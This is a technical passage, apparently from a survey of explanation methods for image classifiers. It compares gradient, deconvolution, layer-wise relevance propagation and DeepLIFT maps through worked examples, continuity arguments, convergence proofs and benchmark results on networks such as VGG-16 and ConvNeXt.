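Relevance propagation had the largest AOPC on all three data sets, deconvolution came second and the gradient last. Samek and colleagues took parameters from earlier work and tried three versions of relevance propagation: LRP-α2β1 and the ε rule with ε = 0.01 and ε = 100. The ε rule did slightly better than LRP-α2β1. Running the networks in training mode, in which dropout switches off units at random, gave qualitatively the same results.

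The gradient maps did worse than the random order on SUN397, but with the same classifier they beat it on MIT Places, at least for the first replacements. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. SUN397 images are unlike the classifier's training images, so the derivatives describe small variations of the score in a part of the input space where training had not shaped the score properly. The researchers expected relevance propagation and deconvolution to suffer less because these methods give global explanations.

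The test is hard for a derivative even on familiar images. A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in a particular direction, while the test overwrites 81 pixels at once with arbitrary values. Samek and colleagues made the same point when they compared their result with adversarial examples, where a minor change to the whole image can change the predicted class. The poor result therefore does not mean the derivatives were wrong.

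Samek and colleagues also compared how well the maps compress, on the assumption that a good map highlights the relevant regions and little else. The average file sizes, in kilobytes, were:

| Data set and format | Gradient | Deconvolution | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397, PNG | 183 | 166 | 154 |
| ImageNet, PNG | 177 | 164 | 154 |
| MIT Places, PNG | 183 | 167 | 155 |
| SUN397, JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |
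| ImageNet, JPEG | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| MIT Places, JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |

The order is the same as in the perturbation test. The file sizes confirm that gradient maps are grainier, but they cannot show whether a map is correct, since a blank image would have the smallest file.

### Continuity in the signal and in the input

Whether a backward rule is continuous depends on which quantity changes. If the input is fixed and only the backward signal R varies, the gradient rule, the deconvolution rule and relevance propagation are all continuous. The masks are then fixed too, so the gradient rule multiplies R by a constant, either 0 or 1. The deconvolution rule, max(0, R), bends at zero but does not jump, and relevance propagation leaves R unchanged.

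The jump appears when the input varies, because a pre-activation can then cross zero and switch a mask. Deconvolution has no masks, so it avoids this jump. But in a network without pooling, it does so only because its map is the same for every image, and such a map is continuous whether or not it captures the object in any of them.

Relevance propagation is more complicated because its rule at the weighted sums also depends on the input. LRP-0 divides by the pre-activation there, so the mask returns as the ratio aⱼ/zⱼ and the rule equals Gradient×Input. Samek and colleagues are right that relevance propagation does not multiply by an indicator at the rectifier, but for LRP-0 the same discontinuity appears one step later.

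The ε rule turns this jump into a steep slope. With ε = 0.01, the factor z/(z + ε) that replaces the mask rises from 0.5 at z = 0.01 to 0.91 at z = 0.1. In the example network, the rule's map for f is (0.50, 1.49) at (1.01, 1) and (0.09, 1.89) at (1.1, 1). The second map is close to the (0, 2) of Gradient×Input. The rule is continuous, but a small change in the input still changes the map nearly as much as a jump would.

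A map that jumps as the input changes need not be local. For example, a network might add up 100 pixels and apply one rectifier, ReLU(x1 + … + x100). Its gradient is 1 at every pixel if the sum is positive and 0 at every pixel if it is negative, so the map jumps when the sum crosses zero but covers the whole image whenever it is not blank. A map can also be local without jumping. Deconvolution applied to ReLU(x1) gives the first pixel a score of 1 and all others a score of 0, for every input.

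Guided backpropagation is a similar counterexample in trained networks. It uses the same masks as the gradient, so its maps can jump at kinks, but they usually show the outline of an entire object.

The argument seems to use "local" in two senses. A gradient is local in the input space because it describes the network exactly only up to the nearest kink, but this does not imply that the map is local in the image, with high scores only on small parts of the object. The car example involves another distinction, between how changing a feature would affect the score and how much the feature currently contributes to it. This distinction exists even in a linear model, which has no kinks.

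### Signs, inputs and normalization

A linear model can also reproduce part of the 2015 ranking. Suppose that the score is 4u + 2v − 3w and that u = 0.5, v = 2 and w = 1. The contributions of the three features are 2, 4 and −3, so the score is 3. Setting the features to zero one at a time gives:

| Order of removal | Score at each step | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| By size of derivative: u, w, v | 3, 1, 4, 0 | 1 |
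| By signed contribution: v, u, w | 3, −1, −3, 0 | 3.25 |

Ranking by the size of the derivative puts w second, although removing w raises the score, and v last, although v contributes the most. Ranking by signed contribution corrects both errors. There are no rectifiers, so continuity does not explain the large difference in AOPC.

In the 2015 test, Samek and colleagues similarly reduced the gradient's three colour values at each pixel to an unsigned norm but added up the relevances with their signs. They did not test Gradient×Input, which would have separated the effect of the input and the signs from that of the backward rule. The closest method they tested was the ε rule with ε = 0.01, since a small ε makes the rule nearly equal to Gradient×Input. The ε rule's good result therefore suggests that weighting by the input and keeping the signs gave relevance propagation much of its advantage.

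A follow-up by several of the same researchers supports this reading. In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, they compared five relevance rules on about 5,000 images each from ImageNet and MIT Places. The ε rule with ε = 1 ranked the pixels best on both datasets, and the positive-only rule did worst, even though it is the one that stays continuous at a kink. On CIFAR-10, they measured the area under the falling score curve, where lower is better. The ε rule with ε = 0.01 scored 37.10, and LRP-α2β1 scored 56.13.

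However, ε = 0.01 did not give exactly Gradient×Input in these networks. The formula that Samek and colleagues give leaves the bias out of the denominator, which breaks the equivalence. The networks also contain local renormalization layers, which divide each activation by a quantity that grows with the activations around it:

yₖ = xₖ / (1 + bS)ᶜ, where S = Σᵢ xᵢ².

Bach and colleagues simply ignored such layers in the backward pass and sent all the relevance of yₖ to xₖ. The gradient also takes into account that a stronger neighbour, or a stronger xₖ, increases the denominator. Multiplying the derivatives of yₖ by the inputs and adding them up gives

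yₖ · (1 − 2c · bS/(1 + bS)).

With c = 0.75 and bS = 1, the total is a quarter of yₖ, and if bS exceeds 2, the total has the opposite sign. Gradient×Input and the ε rule can therefore differ greatly in such a network even if ε is negligible.

The follow-up paper tested a rule for these layers based on a first-order Taylor expansion, which also gives relevance to the neighbours that suppress a unit. This rule lowered the result for ε = 0.01 from 37.10 to 35.47 on CIFAR-10 and by about 27 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop was larger than the gap of about 21 between ε = 0.01 and ε = 1 when the layers were ignored. The treatment of these layers, which has nothing to do with rectifiers, can thus matter as much as the choice between two relevance rules.

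Samek and colleagues used unsigned norms for both methods and multiplied neither by the input, so signs and input values cannot explain why deconvolution beat the gradient in 2015. Deconvolution may have won because its rule is continuous, or because it emphasises edges, an effect that Mahendran and Vedaldi traced to the rectified signal. The occlusion test of Binder and colleagues favours the second explanation, because guided backpropagation also beat the gradient there, even though both use the same discontinuous masks.

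### Jumps at a kink

Continuity in the input is still a useful property, since a user would expect similar explanations for two nearly identical images with nearly the same score. In the max(x1, x2) network of Montavon and colleagues, Gradient×Input moves the whole score from x2 to x1 when x1 overtakes x2, while the positive-only rule changes the map gradually. For x1 > x2 > 0, it gives

(x1 − x2/2, x2/2),

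and for x2 > x1 > 0 it gives (x1/2, x2 − x1/2). If both inputs equal a, each formula gives (a/2, a/2), so the map has no jump. But at (2, 1), the rule assigns 0.5 to x2, even though removing x2 would leave the maximum at 2.

Gibaru and Nyiri proved in November 2026 how several relevance rules behave at kinks in general. Their theorem covers networks of weighted sums, rectifiers and max-pooling, at points where a single unit switches. Suppose that unit v in the first hidden layer has just become active, with a very small pre-activation zᵥ, and let Gᵥ be the derivative of the output with respect to its activation. Under LRP-0, the unit's relevance is zᵥGᵥ, and its message to input i is

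(xᵢwᵢᵥ / zᵥ) · zᵥGᵥ = xᵢwᵢᵥGᵥ.

The small number zᵥ cancels, so the message appears at full size as soon as the unit switches on. For a unit in a higher layer, the derivative of zᵥ with respect to xᵢ replaces the weight wᵢᵥ. If relevance assigned to biases is included, the changes add up to zero, so the jump cannot be detected from the total score.

The positive-only rule divides the unit's relevance by the sum of its positive contributions. This sum does not go to zero at a kink, because zᵥ is small only when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The unit's messages therefore shrink to zero along with its relevance, which makes the map continuous at the kink.

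LRP-α2β1 is usually continuous for the same reason, except when the newly active unit makes the only positive or the only negative contribution to a unit above it. The rule gives fixed shares of a unit's relevance to the positive and the negative contributions, however small these are, so the newly active unit immediately receives the entire share for that sign.

The example network has this exception at (1, 1). When x1 is slightly larger than x2, the active units are h1 and h2, and h2 makes the only negative contribution to f. When x1 is slightly smaller, the active units are h1 and h3, and both contribute positively. With the fallback described earlier for units whose contributions all have one sign, the maps for f on the two sides are:

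| Method | Map at (1.01, 1) | Map at (0.99, 1) | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | (0, 2) | (−0.99, 3) | 1.99 |
| Positive-only rule | (1.005, 0.995) | (0.99, 1.02) | 0.04 |
| LRP-α2β1 | (−1.99, 3.99) | (0.97, 1.04) | 5.91 |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (−1, 3) | 4 |
| Deconvolution | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3) | 0 |

As the two points approach (1, 1), Gradient×Input jumps between (0, 2) and (−1, 3), and LRP-α2β1 jumps between (−2, 4) and (1, 1). The positive-only rule approaches (1, 1) from both sides. Two units switch at this point, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. However, only one of them is active on each side, and the formula for LRP-0 still gives the correct jump.

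LRP-α2β1 therefore jumps further here than Gradient×Input. In the max(x1, x2) network it would not jump at all, because every hidden unit has a positive output weight, so none can introduce a first negative contribution.

The jump in Gradient×Input is also correct here, because the effect of x1 on f does change from 0 to −1. No continuous rule could give the correct local formula on both sides of the kink. Near the kink, the positive-only map gives each input half of the score, which matches neither formula.

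### Max-pooling and a test with tiny noise

The theorem gives a different result for max-pooling. A max-pooling unit sends all its relevance to the position that holds the maximum. If another position overtakes it, all the relevance moves there at once, under every rule that Gibaru and Nyiri studied. They illustrate this with a unit that computes max(x1, x2). When both inputs are close to a and x2 overtakes x1, the map jumps from about (a, 0) to about (0, a), even under the positive-only rule. The rectifier version computes the same function for positive inputs and has no such jump, so continuity depends on how the network computes a function as well as on the backward rule. To avoid the jump, Montavon and colleagues recommend dividing relevance among the pooled positions in proportion to their activations.

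The networks in the 2015 test contained max-pooling, and all three methods sent the signal to the position of the maximum. Relevance propagation and deconvolution were therefore also discontinuous in the input, a point missing from the argument about rectifiers.

Gibaru and Nyiri measured how much the jumps matter in VGG-16. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs. The score hardly changed, but in a typical photograph 176 of the 13.6 million rectifiers switched, and the winner changed in 2,785 pooling windows. Measured by the sum of absolute differences, the LRP-0 map changed by 1.5%, the positive-only map by 0.06% and the LRP-α2β1 map by 0.073%. The map from a rule that adjusts the weights of positive and negative contributions to each unit's activity changed by 0.11%.

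These numbers fit the theorem, although many units switched at once and the theorem covers only one at a time. The exception for LRP-α2β1 is probably rare in VGG-16, where most units have many inputs and so already receive contributions of both signs. The pooling windows need a different explanation because every rule can jump there. According to the theorem, the jump is zero if the old and new winners pass their relevance to the input in the same way. Neighbouring positions in a 2×2 window cover largely overlapping patches of the image, so many of these jumps may be small.

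Gibaru and Nyiri also ran a perturbation test on 200 photographs. They blurred 16×16-pixel patches, once from most to least relevant and once in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two score curves. A larger area indicates a better ranking. LRP-0 reached 0.053, little better than a random map at −0.001, while the positive-only rule and LRP-α2β1 both reached 0.431.

This result suggests that input weighting and signs don't fully explain the 2015 ranking, since LRP-0 has both. It is compatible with an advantage for continuous rules, but the signs in the LRP-0 map also alternated from pixel to pixel and largely cancelled within each patch. Gibaru and Nyiri note that maps that cover the object score higher on their measure. Their test and the 2016 comparison, in which the positive-only rule came last, gave opposite results, but they used different networks, replacement methods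 and measures, so the reason remains open.

### Ground truth from CLEVR-XAI

Perturbation tests use images unlike any the network was trained on. The CLEVR-XAI test of Arras and colleagues avoids this problem by leaving the images intact and checking only whether a map falls on the object the question is about. A typical question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Each scene has 3 to 10 objects, so a map that highlights all of them fails. The network had 12 layers and answered 98.2% of the questions about single objects correctly.

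Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total that lies on the target object. Rank accuracy takes as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the object has pixels and measures the share that lies on the object. A map has to fill the whole object to get a rank accuracy of 1. For correctly answered questions about single objects, the average results were:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
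| Positive-only rule with a special rule for pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Positive-only rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The ε rule also did very poorly when Arras and colleagues used it in every layer with ε = 0.001. This is consistent with the low result for Gradient×Input.

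The positive-only rule came first, as the continuity argument would suggest, but deconvolution fell from second place in 2015 to last, probably because this network had no max-pooling and therefore no switches. With deconvolution at every rectifier, the map could not depend on the image, and its accuracy was close to zero. The result in the table comes from a version that used deconvolution only in the convolutional layers and ordinary gradients above them. The masks in those gradients improved the map, although masks can introduce jumps. Guided backpropagation, which uses masks in all layers, did better still.

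Some evidence suggests that gradient maps cover objects less completely. For objects of more than 1,000 pixels, the gradient's mass accuracy was 0.82, close to the best relevance rule's 0.91, but its rank accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.73. Most of the gradient's total lay on the object, but its highest-scoring pixels did not cover the whole object. This matches what Samek and colleagues meant by local features, but it does not show that the masks are the cause.

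The exact numbers depend on several choices. Arras and colleagues used the benchmark to select the best version of each method, including the best of ten ways to combine the colour channels. The grey background had nonzero pixel values, which put Gradient×Input at a disadvantage, because centring the values near zero would have removed most of the background from its maps. To check that the network relies on the target object, they also looked separately at questions about colour, which the network can answer only from that object, and found similar results.

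A high score on this benchmark does not show that a method is faithful to the network. *When Explanations Lie* (2020) reports that relevance propagation, the positive-only rule, deconvolution and guided backpropagation all fail a sanity check based on the network's parameters. Arras and colleagues replied that they saw no such problem in their 12-layer network and suggested that the problem may mainly affect very deep networks.

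Some maps stay stable when an image barely changes because they are continuous in the input, and the kinks that break this continuity probably contribute to the grain in gradient maps. Continuity does not explain how much of an object a map covers, because deconvolution can be continuous and still ignore the image, while guided backpropagation is discontinuous and still shows whole outlines. The 2015 experiment could not isolate the mask's effect because the methods also differed in their use of signs, input values and normalization layers. A more direct test would replace the mask's step with a gradual slope and keep everything else the same.

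## Positive-only relevance: what is lost when negative evidence is dropped

The positive-only rule divides a unit's relevance among the lower units that raise its pre-activation and gives nothing to those that lower it. It is the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺) Rⱼ.

If the score is positive, no relevance in the network is negative. The rule has done well in tests of whether a map covers the right object, and its maps don't change abruptly at kinks in the network's function. But the maps hardly change when the rule is used to explain a different class.

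### Origins of the rule

Deep Taylor decomposition derives the rule from root points, which are sets of lower-layer activations at which a unit's pre-activation would be zero. To find a root point for unit j, it shrinks the activations that have positive weights to j by the same fraction t and leaves the others unchanged. Without a bias, the pre-activation falls from zⱼ to zⱼ − t·zⱼ⁺ and reaches zero at t = zⱼ/zⱼ⁺. Lower unit i contributes t·zᵢⱼ⁺ to this fall, which is a fraction zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ of the total, so it receives that fraction of j's relevance.

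In the example network, h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) has the root point (1, 1) when the input is (2, 1), because lowering x1 from 2 to 1 switches the unit off. Only x1 differs between the two points, so x1 gets all the relevance of h2. Under LRP-0, x2 would get a share of the opposite sign.

The derivation assumes activations that are never negative, which rectifiers guarantee in the hidden layers, but pixels can be negative after normalization. If pixels lie between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, deep Taylor decomposition divides relevance in proportion to wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − l) for positive weights and wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − u) for negative weights. Neither product can be negative. A dark pixel with a negative weight therefore gets positive relevance, since a brighter pixel would have lowered the unit's activation.

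Excitation Backprop arrives at the same rule by treating zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ as the probability that a random walk starting at the output steps from unit j down to unit i. A pixel's share of the score is the probability that the walk ends there. *When Explanations Lie* therefore analyses Excitation Backprop, LRP-α1β0 and the hidden-layer rule of deep Taylor decomposition as one rule.

The random walk also makes it possible to count relevance by image region and hidden unit at once, which Gibaru and Nyiri did for VGG-16 on 200 photographs of cats and dogs. In the median photograph, the animal's head covered 21% of the image and received 51% of the pixel relevance. Half of the head's relevance passed through only 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer. These numbers describe where the rule sends relevance but, as Gibaru and Nyiri point out, are not a test of whether the network needs those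 channels.

### The example network

At (2, 1), only h1 contributes positively to f, so it receives the whole score of 2 and divides it between x1 and x2 in the ratio 2 to 1. The resulting map is (4/3, 2/3). For g, which has a score of 4, h1 receives 3 and h2 receives 1. Unit h1 passes 2 to x1 and 1 to x2, and h2 passes its 1 to x1, so the map is (3, 1).

Both maps add up to the score, and both rank x1 first, although f depends only on x2. They are about 8 degrees apart, compared with 45 degrees for the guided maps and 90 for the correct ones.

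Different output weights would not help, because h1 always passes two-thirds of its relevance to x1, and h2 passes all of its relevance to x1. Any positive output score therefore assigns at least two-thirds of its value to x1.

Gibaru and Nyiri show that the rule is equivalent to a modified backward pass multiplied by the input. For non-negative inputs, this pass replaces all negative weights with zero and multiplies the signal at each unit by zⱼ/zⱼ⁺, the fraction of the positive contributions left after subtracting the negative ones. This fraction is 1 at h1, 1/2 at h2 and 2/3 at f. Negative contributions still affect the map, but only by weakening every signal that passes through the unit, so the map cannot show which feature they came from.

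### Support that travels through negative weights

Half of x2's influence on f runs through h2. The positive-only rule gives h2 no relevance for f, so it discards this support for f along with the evidence against f.

In the network of Shrikumar and colleagues, y = 1 − h and h = ReLU(1 − i1 − i2), so the inputs can raise y only by lowering h. Guided backpropagation and the positive-only rule therefore both assign zero to both inputs. At i1 = 0.2 and i2 = 0.3, the only positive contribution to y is its bias, so the positive-only rule assigns the entire score of 0.5 to the bias.

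LRP-0 gives h a relevance of −0.5. Unit h has a pre-activation of 0.5, made up of 1 from its bias, −0.2 from i1 and −0.3 from i2. LRP-0 splits the relevance in proportion to these contributions, so the bias receives −1, i1 receives 0.2 and i2 receives 0.3. The negative relevance at h becomes positive evidence at the inputs, and a rule that deletes negative relevance at h loses that evidence.

In a deeper network, a path from a positive input to the output supports the output if it passes through an even number of negative weights. The positive-only rule keeps only the paths with no negative weights. If half of all weights were negative, at random, half of the paths through ten layers of weights would support the output, but the rule would keep only about one in a thousand of all paths.

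### How DeepLIFT keeps signed contributions

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to explain how the output differs from its value for a reference input, such as a blank image. The inputs' contributions must add up to this difference. The backward signal is a multiplier, which is a unit's contribution divided by the change in its activation. Multipliers combine along a path as derivatives do. At a weighted sum, the multiplier is the signed weight. At a rectifier, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses the change in the unit's activation divided by the change in its pre-activation.

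In the earlier example, y = 1 − h, the reference input (0, 0) gives h = 1 and y = 0. At (1, 1), the pre-activation of h has fallen from 1 to −1 and its activation from 1 to 0, so the multiplier at the rectifier is 1/2. Both weights on each path are −1, so their product is 1, and each input contributes 0.5. The contributions add up to the rise in y, even though the gradient at (1, 1) is zero.

The Rescale rule can still overlook a feature when positive and negative contributions are combined in one unit. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with the function min(i1, i2), which a network can compute as i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2). When i1 = 3 and i2 = 2, the rule assigns the whole output of 2 to i2 and nothing to i1.

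Their RevealCancel rule follows the positive change (3, from i1) and the negative change (−2, from i2) separately through the rectifier. It measures the effect of each change once on its own and once after the other change, then takes the average:

| Change | Effect alone | Effect after the other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 from i1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| −2 from i2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

The output subtracts the rectifier, so i1 gets 3 − 2 = 1 and i2 gets 0 − (−1) = 1.

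In the example network at (2, 1), with a reference of zero, the Rescale rule gives the map (0, 2) for f, and RevealCancel gives (−0.5, 2.5). The −0.5 is the average effect of adding x1, which lowers f from 3 to 2 if x2 is already present and has no effect if x2 is zero. Averages over all orders of adding the features are called Shapley values. Shrikumar and colleagues describe RevealCancel as an approximation to them, and in this small network it is exact.

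"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" tested class sensitivity by erasing pixels to turn one handwritten digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. It erased up to 20% of each image's pixels, choosing those that scored higher for the original digit than for the target. On 1,000 images, DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule outperformed the other backpropagation methods. Guided backpropagation did poorly, and the paper suggests this is because the method discards negative gradients.

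A second test used simulated DNA with short inserted patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. Guided backpropagation times input gave positive scores to the TAL1 pattern even for the output that detects GATA1. Because the sequences and labels were generated for the test, it was known that this output should not rely on TAL1.

### Why later layers stop mattering

For a fixed image, the positive-only rule is a product of matrices. Let the matrix Zₗ⁺ contain the shares zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ of layer l, with one column for each upper unit j. If r is the relevance at the top, the map is

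Z₁⁺ Z₂⁺ ⋯ Z_L⁺ r.

None of these matrices has a negative entry. *When Explanations Lie* proves that a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix cγᵀ, where c and γ are vectors. Multiplying it by r gives c times the number γᵀr. The top layers then affect only the size of the map and possibly its overall sign. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, so a viewer cannot see the difference in size.

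The proof uses the angles between the columns. The columns of Z₁⁺ form a cone in the region where all coordinates are zero or positive. Each column of Z₁⁺Z₂⁺ is a sum of those columns with nonnegative weights, so it lies in the same cone. Let sₙ be the cosine of the widest angle between any two columns after n matrices. sₙ never decreases and cannot exceed 1, so it converges. Its limit must be 1, because otherwise further mixing would keep raising sₙ by at least a constant factor until it exceeded 1. The theorem excludes matrices whose limit has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles, because they do not mix enough.

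In the example network, the columns for h1 and h2 are (2/3, 1/3) and (1, 0), about 27 degrees apart. The output layer mixes them, so the maps for f and g are only 8 degrees apart.

The cone keeps narrowing with depth. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit gives two-thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one-third to the other. Relevance of (1, 0) at the top becomes (2/3, 1/3), then (5/9, 4/9), then (14/27, 13/27). Starting from (0, 1) gives the same numbers in reverse. After three layers, only 1/27 of the original difference between the two starting points is left. In simulations with the layer sizes of VGG-16, chains of random nonnegative matrices converged exponentially, and after seven layers the columns were identical up to rounding error.

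Convolutional layers converge more slowly across the image. Units that cover separate patches share no inputs, so their columns stay orthogonal, and convergence at first happens separately at each position. At that stage, later layers can still change how much relevance each part of the image gets, but not which details stand out within that part.

#### A test with random relevance

*When Explanations Lie* measures convergence in trained networks with a test called cosine similarity convergence. It replaces the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, sends both down through the network with the same rule and computes the cosine of the angle between the results. A cosine near 1 means that the results retain almost nothing from the upper layer except its scale.

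The test used 200 images for each network. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the cosine reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified backward rules, including guided backpropagation and deconvolution. The clear exceptions were LRP-0 and DeepLIFT. Even in a six-layer network, the median cosine for the positive-only rule was within a millionth of 1.

The maps showed the same split. The structural similarity (SSIM) between maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class was close to 1 with the converging rules and between 0.4 and 0.8 with the other methods.

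DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because negative weights can turn its positive signal into a negative one and vice versa. *When Explanations Lie* also tested a version of DeepLIFT without this exchange, where positive weights carry only the positive signal and negative weights only the negative one. Each signal then has its own chain of matrices, and this version converged. Because the two versions differ in just one step, this is strong evidence that the exchange prevents convergence.

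### Negative filtering and alignment with the input

Rank-one convergence explains why the maps for different outputs look alike, but not why they look like the image. Zheng and colleagues argue that deleting negative terms aligns the backward signal more closely with the input. They define a negative filtering rule as one that deletes terms from the ordinary gradient pass and thereby increases the inner product between the signal and the activations of the layer below. Deleting negative terms has this effect because activations are never negative. The definition covers guided backpropagation, RectGrad and, if its normalization is ignored, the positive-only rule.

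The cosine between a map and the input measures their alignment. In the example network, the gradients of f and g have cosines of 0.45 and 0.89 with the input (2, 1). Before its final multiplication by the input, the positive-only rule gives (2/3, 2/3) for f and (3/2, 1) for g, with cosines of 0.95 and 0.99. The rule moves both maps toward the input and thus toward each other.

One of their theorems extends the image recovery result of Nie and colleagues from Gaussian weights to any random weights that favour no direction. A second theorem shows that if the signal reaching a hidden layer already resembles that layer's activations, the signal below it aligns with the input better than it would with independent random values at the hidden layer. This theorem assumes that the weight vectors in a layer are equally long and at right angles to each other, which is nearly true of random weights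 in high dimensions. Alignment can therefore build up from layer to layer, even when the top layers have random weights.

To check this on VGG-16, Zheng and colleagues replaced the gradient rule with a filtering rule one layer at a time, starting from the top. Alignment tended to rise with each replacement, but it was clearly weaker in the trained network than in a random one. The trained weight vectors were further from perpendicular to each other and varied more in length, and the maps lost background details such as leaves. The theory is therefore less exact for trained networks, which are the ones people want to explain.

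#### Tests against other explanations

Zheng and colleagues compared their theory with three others, starting with the proof of Nie and colleagues. For this comparison, Zheng and colleagues filled VGG-16 with Gaussian weights, with non-Gaussian weights that had no preferred direction, and with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The first two kinds gave similar alignment, and the uniform weights did much worse. This result supports the more general theorem but does not refute the older one, which covers only Gaussian weights.

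To argue against rank-one convergence, they removed most of the weights in the top layers instead of randomizing them. In the fully connected layer, for example, they kept only 0.25% of the input units. If the backward pass has converged, later layers should hardly matter, but the maps lost much of their content. However, the convergence theorem excludes matrices with empty columns or columns at right angles, and removing so many weights may well produce such matrices. In a convolutional network, removing relevance from most positions can also change the map without changing the details at the positions that remain.

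The third test addressed the argument of Binder and colleagues that large activations stay important after randomization. Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from either the largest 10% of a layer's activations or the smallest 10% of its positive activations. The two maps differed when the pass started in a low layer but were the same when it started in a high layer, so large activations are not necessary for the effect. For the positive-only rule, though, this result is expected from rank-one convergence, because any relevance at a high layer leads to the same map.

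The two theories are compatible. Convergence explains why the starting relevance stops mattering, and alignment suggests which direction the maps approach. Negative filtering also covers guided backpropagation. The convergence theorem does not, because the matrices in guided backpropagation still contain negative weights.

### Measurements on VGG-16

Gibaru and Nyiri measured the faithfulness and class sensitivity of several relevance rules on VGG-16. They measured faithfulness with their perturbation test, which used blurred patches. For class sensitivity, they compared the maps for the predicted class and the class with the second-highest score on 50 photographs. They ignored the signs in the maps and computed the rank correlation between the pixel scores. A correlation of 1 means that both maps rank the pixels in the same order.

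| Rule | Faithfulness | Correlation between classes | Relevance on the animal | Negative relevance | Left to biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.053 | 0.76 | 74% | 50% | 92% |
| Positive-only rule | 0.431 | 1.00 | 82% | 0% | 16% |
| LRP-α2β1 with fallback | 0.431 | 1.00 | 86% | 20% | 32% |
| Random map | −0.001 | – | 58% | – | – |

The positive-only rule is much more faithful than LRP-0 by this measure, even though it ranks the pixels almost identically for both classes. Both results can hold because the perturbation test measures only the predicted class's score. If a photograph has one main object, blurring it lowers that score, so a map that covers the object does well even if it would look the same for every other class.

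The correlation has weaknesses too. The two highest-ranked classes are often similar, such as two breeds of dog, and may depend on the same pixels. All three rules also depend on the pixel values of the same image, which makes any two maps more alike. These effects may explain why even LRP-0 reaches 0.76, but they cannot fully explain the 1.00, since *When Explanations Lie* also found nearly identical maps for randomly chosen classes.

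LRP-α2β1 keeps negative relevance and still reaches 1.00, so dropping negative relevance is not the only cause of convergence. *When Explanations Lie* likewise found that LRP-α2β1 converges on both large networks. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50. Large enough values of α and β prevent convergence but make the maps noisy.

A small calculation shows how a signed rule can converge. Suppose every layer has two units, each with a positive contribution from the unit directly below and a negative one from the other unit in the layer below. Under LRP-α2β1, a relevance of (1, 0) becomes (2, −1), then (5, −4), then (14, −13). Starting from (0, 1) gives (−13, 14) after three layers. The two maps are almost exact opposites, so they look nearly the same without their signs. Whether information from the top survives therefore depends on whether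 the layers amplify one pattern much more than all others, and negative entries do not guarantee it.

### ConvNeXt and the missing 45%

The positive-only rule has a further problem in networks whose hidden values can be negative. Gibaru and Nyiri tested it on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network with GELU activations, layer normalization and skip connections. If a skip connection adds −1 and −2, the sum is −3 and has no positive contribution. The rule passes relevance only to positive contributions, so that unit's relevance disappears. The median photograph lost 45% of the score this way.

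The fallback described earlier solves this problem. With it, the positive-only rule conserved the score and reached a faithfulness of 0.216, the same as LRP-0, so its large advantage on VGG-16 did not carry over to ConvNeXt. The comparison between networks is inexact, however, because LRP-0 no longer equals Gradient×Input in ConvNeXt.

LRP-α2β1 with the fallback also conserved the score, but the absolute values in its median map added up to 21 times the score. A rule whose weights depend on each unit's activity gave the best result, 0.249. When Gibaru and Nyiri kept only the 10% of pixels that this rule ranked highest and blurred the rest, the network still recognized the class in 47% of the photographs it had originally classified correctly. The figure was 41% with the positive-only rule and its fallback.

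### Subtracting the other classes

Subtracting the relevance of competing classes can make positive-only maps more class-sensitive. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) compares two versions of this approach. Both use the positive-only rule in the hidden layers and set negative values in the final map to zero. They differ only in the relevance at the output. The older version, Contrastive LRP, assigns the target class its score z and each of the other N − 1 classes −z/(N − 1).

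This works in the example network. For f, the backward pass starts with 2 at f and −2 at g, and gives

(4/3, 2/3) − (3/2, 1/2) = (−1/6, 1/6).

After the last step, the map is (0, 1/6) for f and (1/3, 0) for g, so each map correctly credits only the input that matters, x2 for f and x1 for g. But the relevance of x2 for f is now 1/6 instead of 2, and the relevances no longer add up to the score. With only two classes, the subtracted map shows why the network prefers one class to the other.

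With many classes, an equal penalty becomes ineffective. Among 1,000 ImageNet classes, each competitor gets only 1/999 of the penalty, even if one of them is the second object in the photograph. Iwana and colleagues instead start with the derivatives of the target's softmax probability. If pₜ is the probability of the target and pₙ that of another class, the starting values are

pₜ(1 − pₜ) for the target and −pₜpₙ for each other class.

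With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the target gets 0.24 and the others get −0.18 and −0.06. The stronger competitor gets three times the penalty of the weaker one, and the values still add up to zero.

Iwana and colleagues tested the method with VGG-16 on 50,000 ImageNet images. They masked the most relevant patch of each image and checked whether the highest score fell on the target object. The method did better than ordinary and contrastive LRP. In a photograph of a spider's web, the map left out almost the entire spider. The method tended to fail when the target filled the image or was a minor part of it, such as chocolate sauce on a dessert.

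Subtracting maps can reveal only the differences that survive the backward pass. If the backward pass converged completely, all positive-only maps would be multiples of one vector, and subtracting them would reveal no new pattern. *When Explanations Lie* reports that in VGG-16, after scaling, the maps for a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel differed by less than 0.0004 in total. A contrastive map magnifies such small differences.

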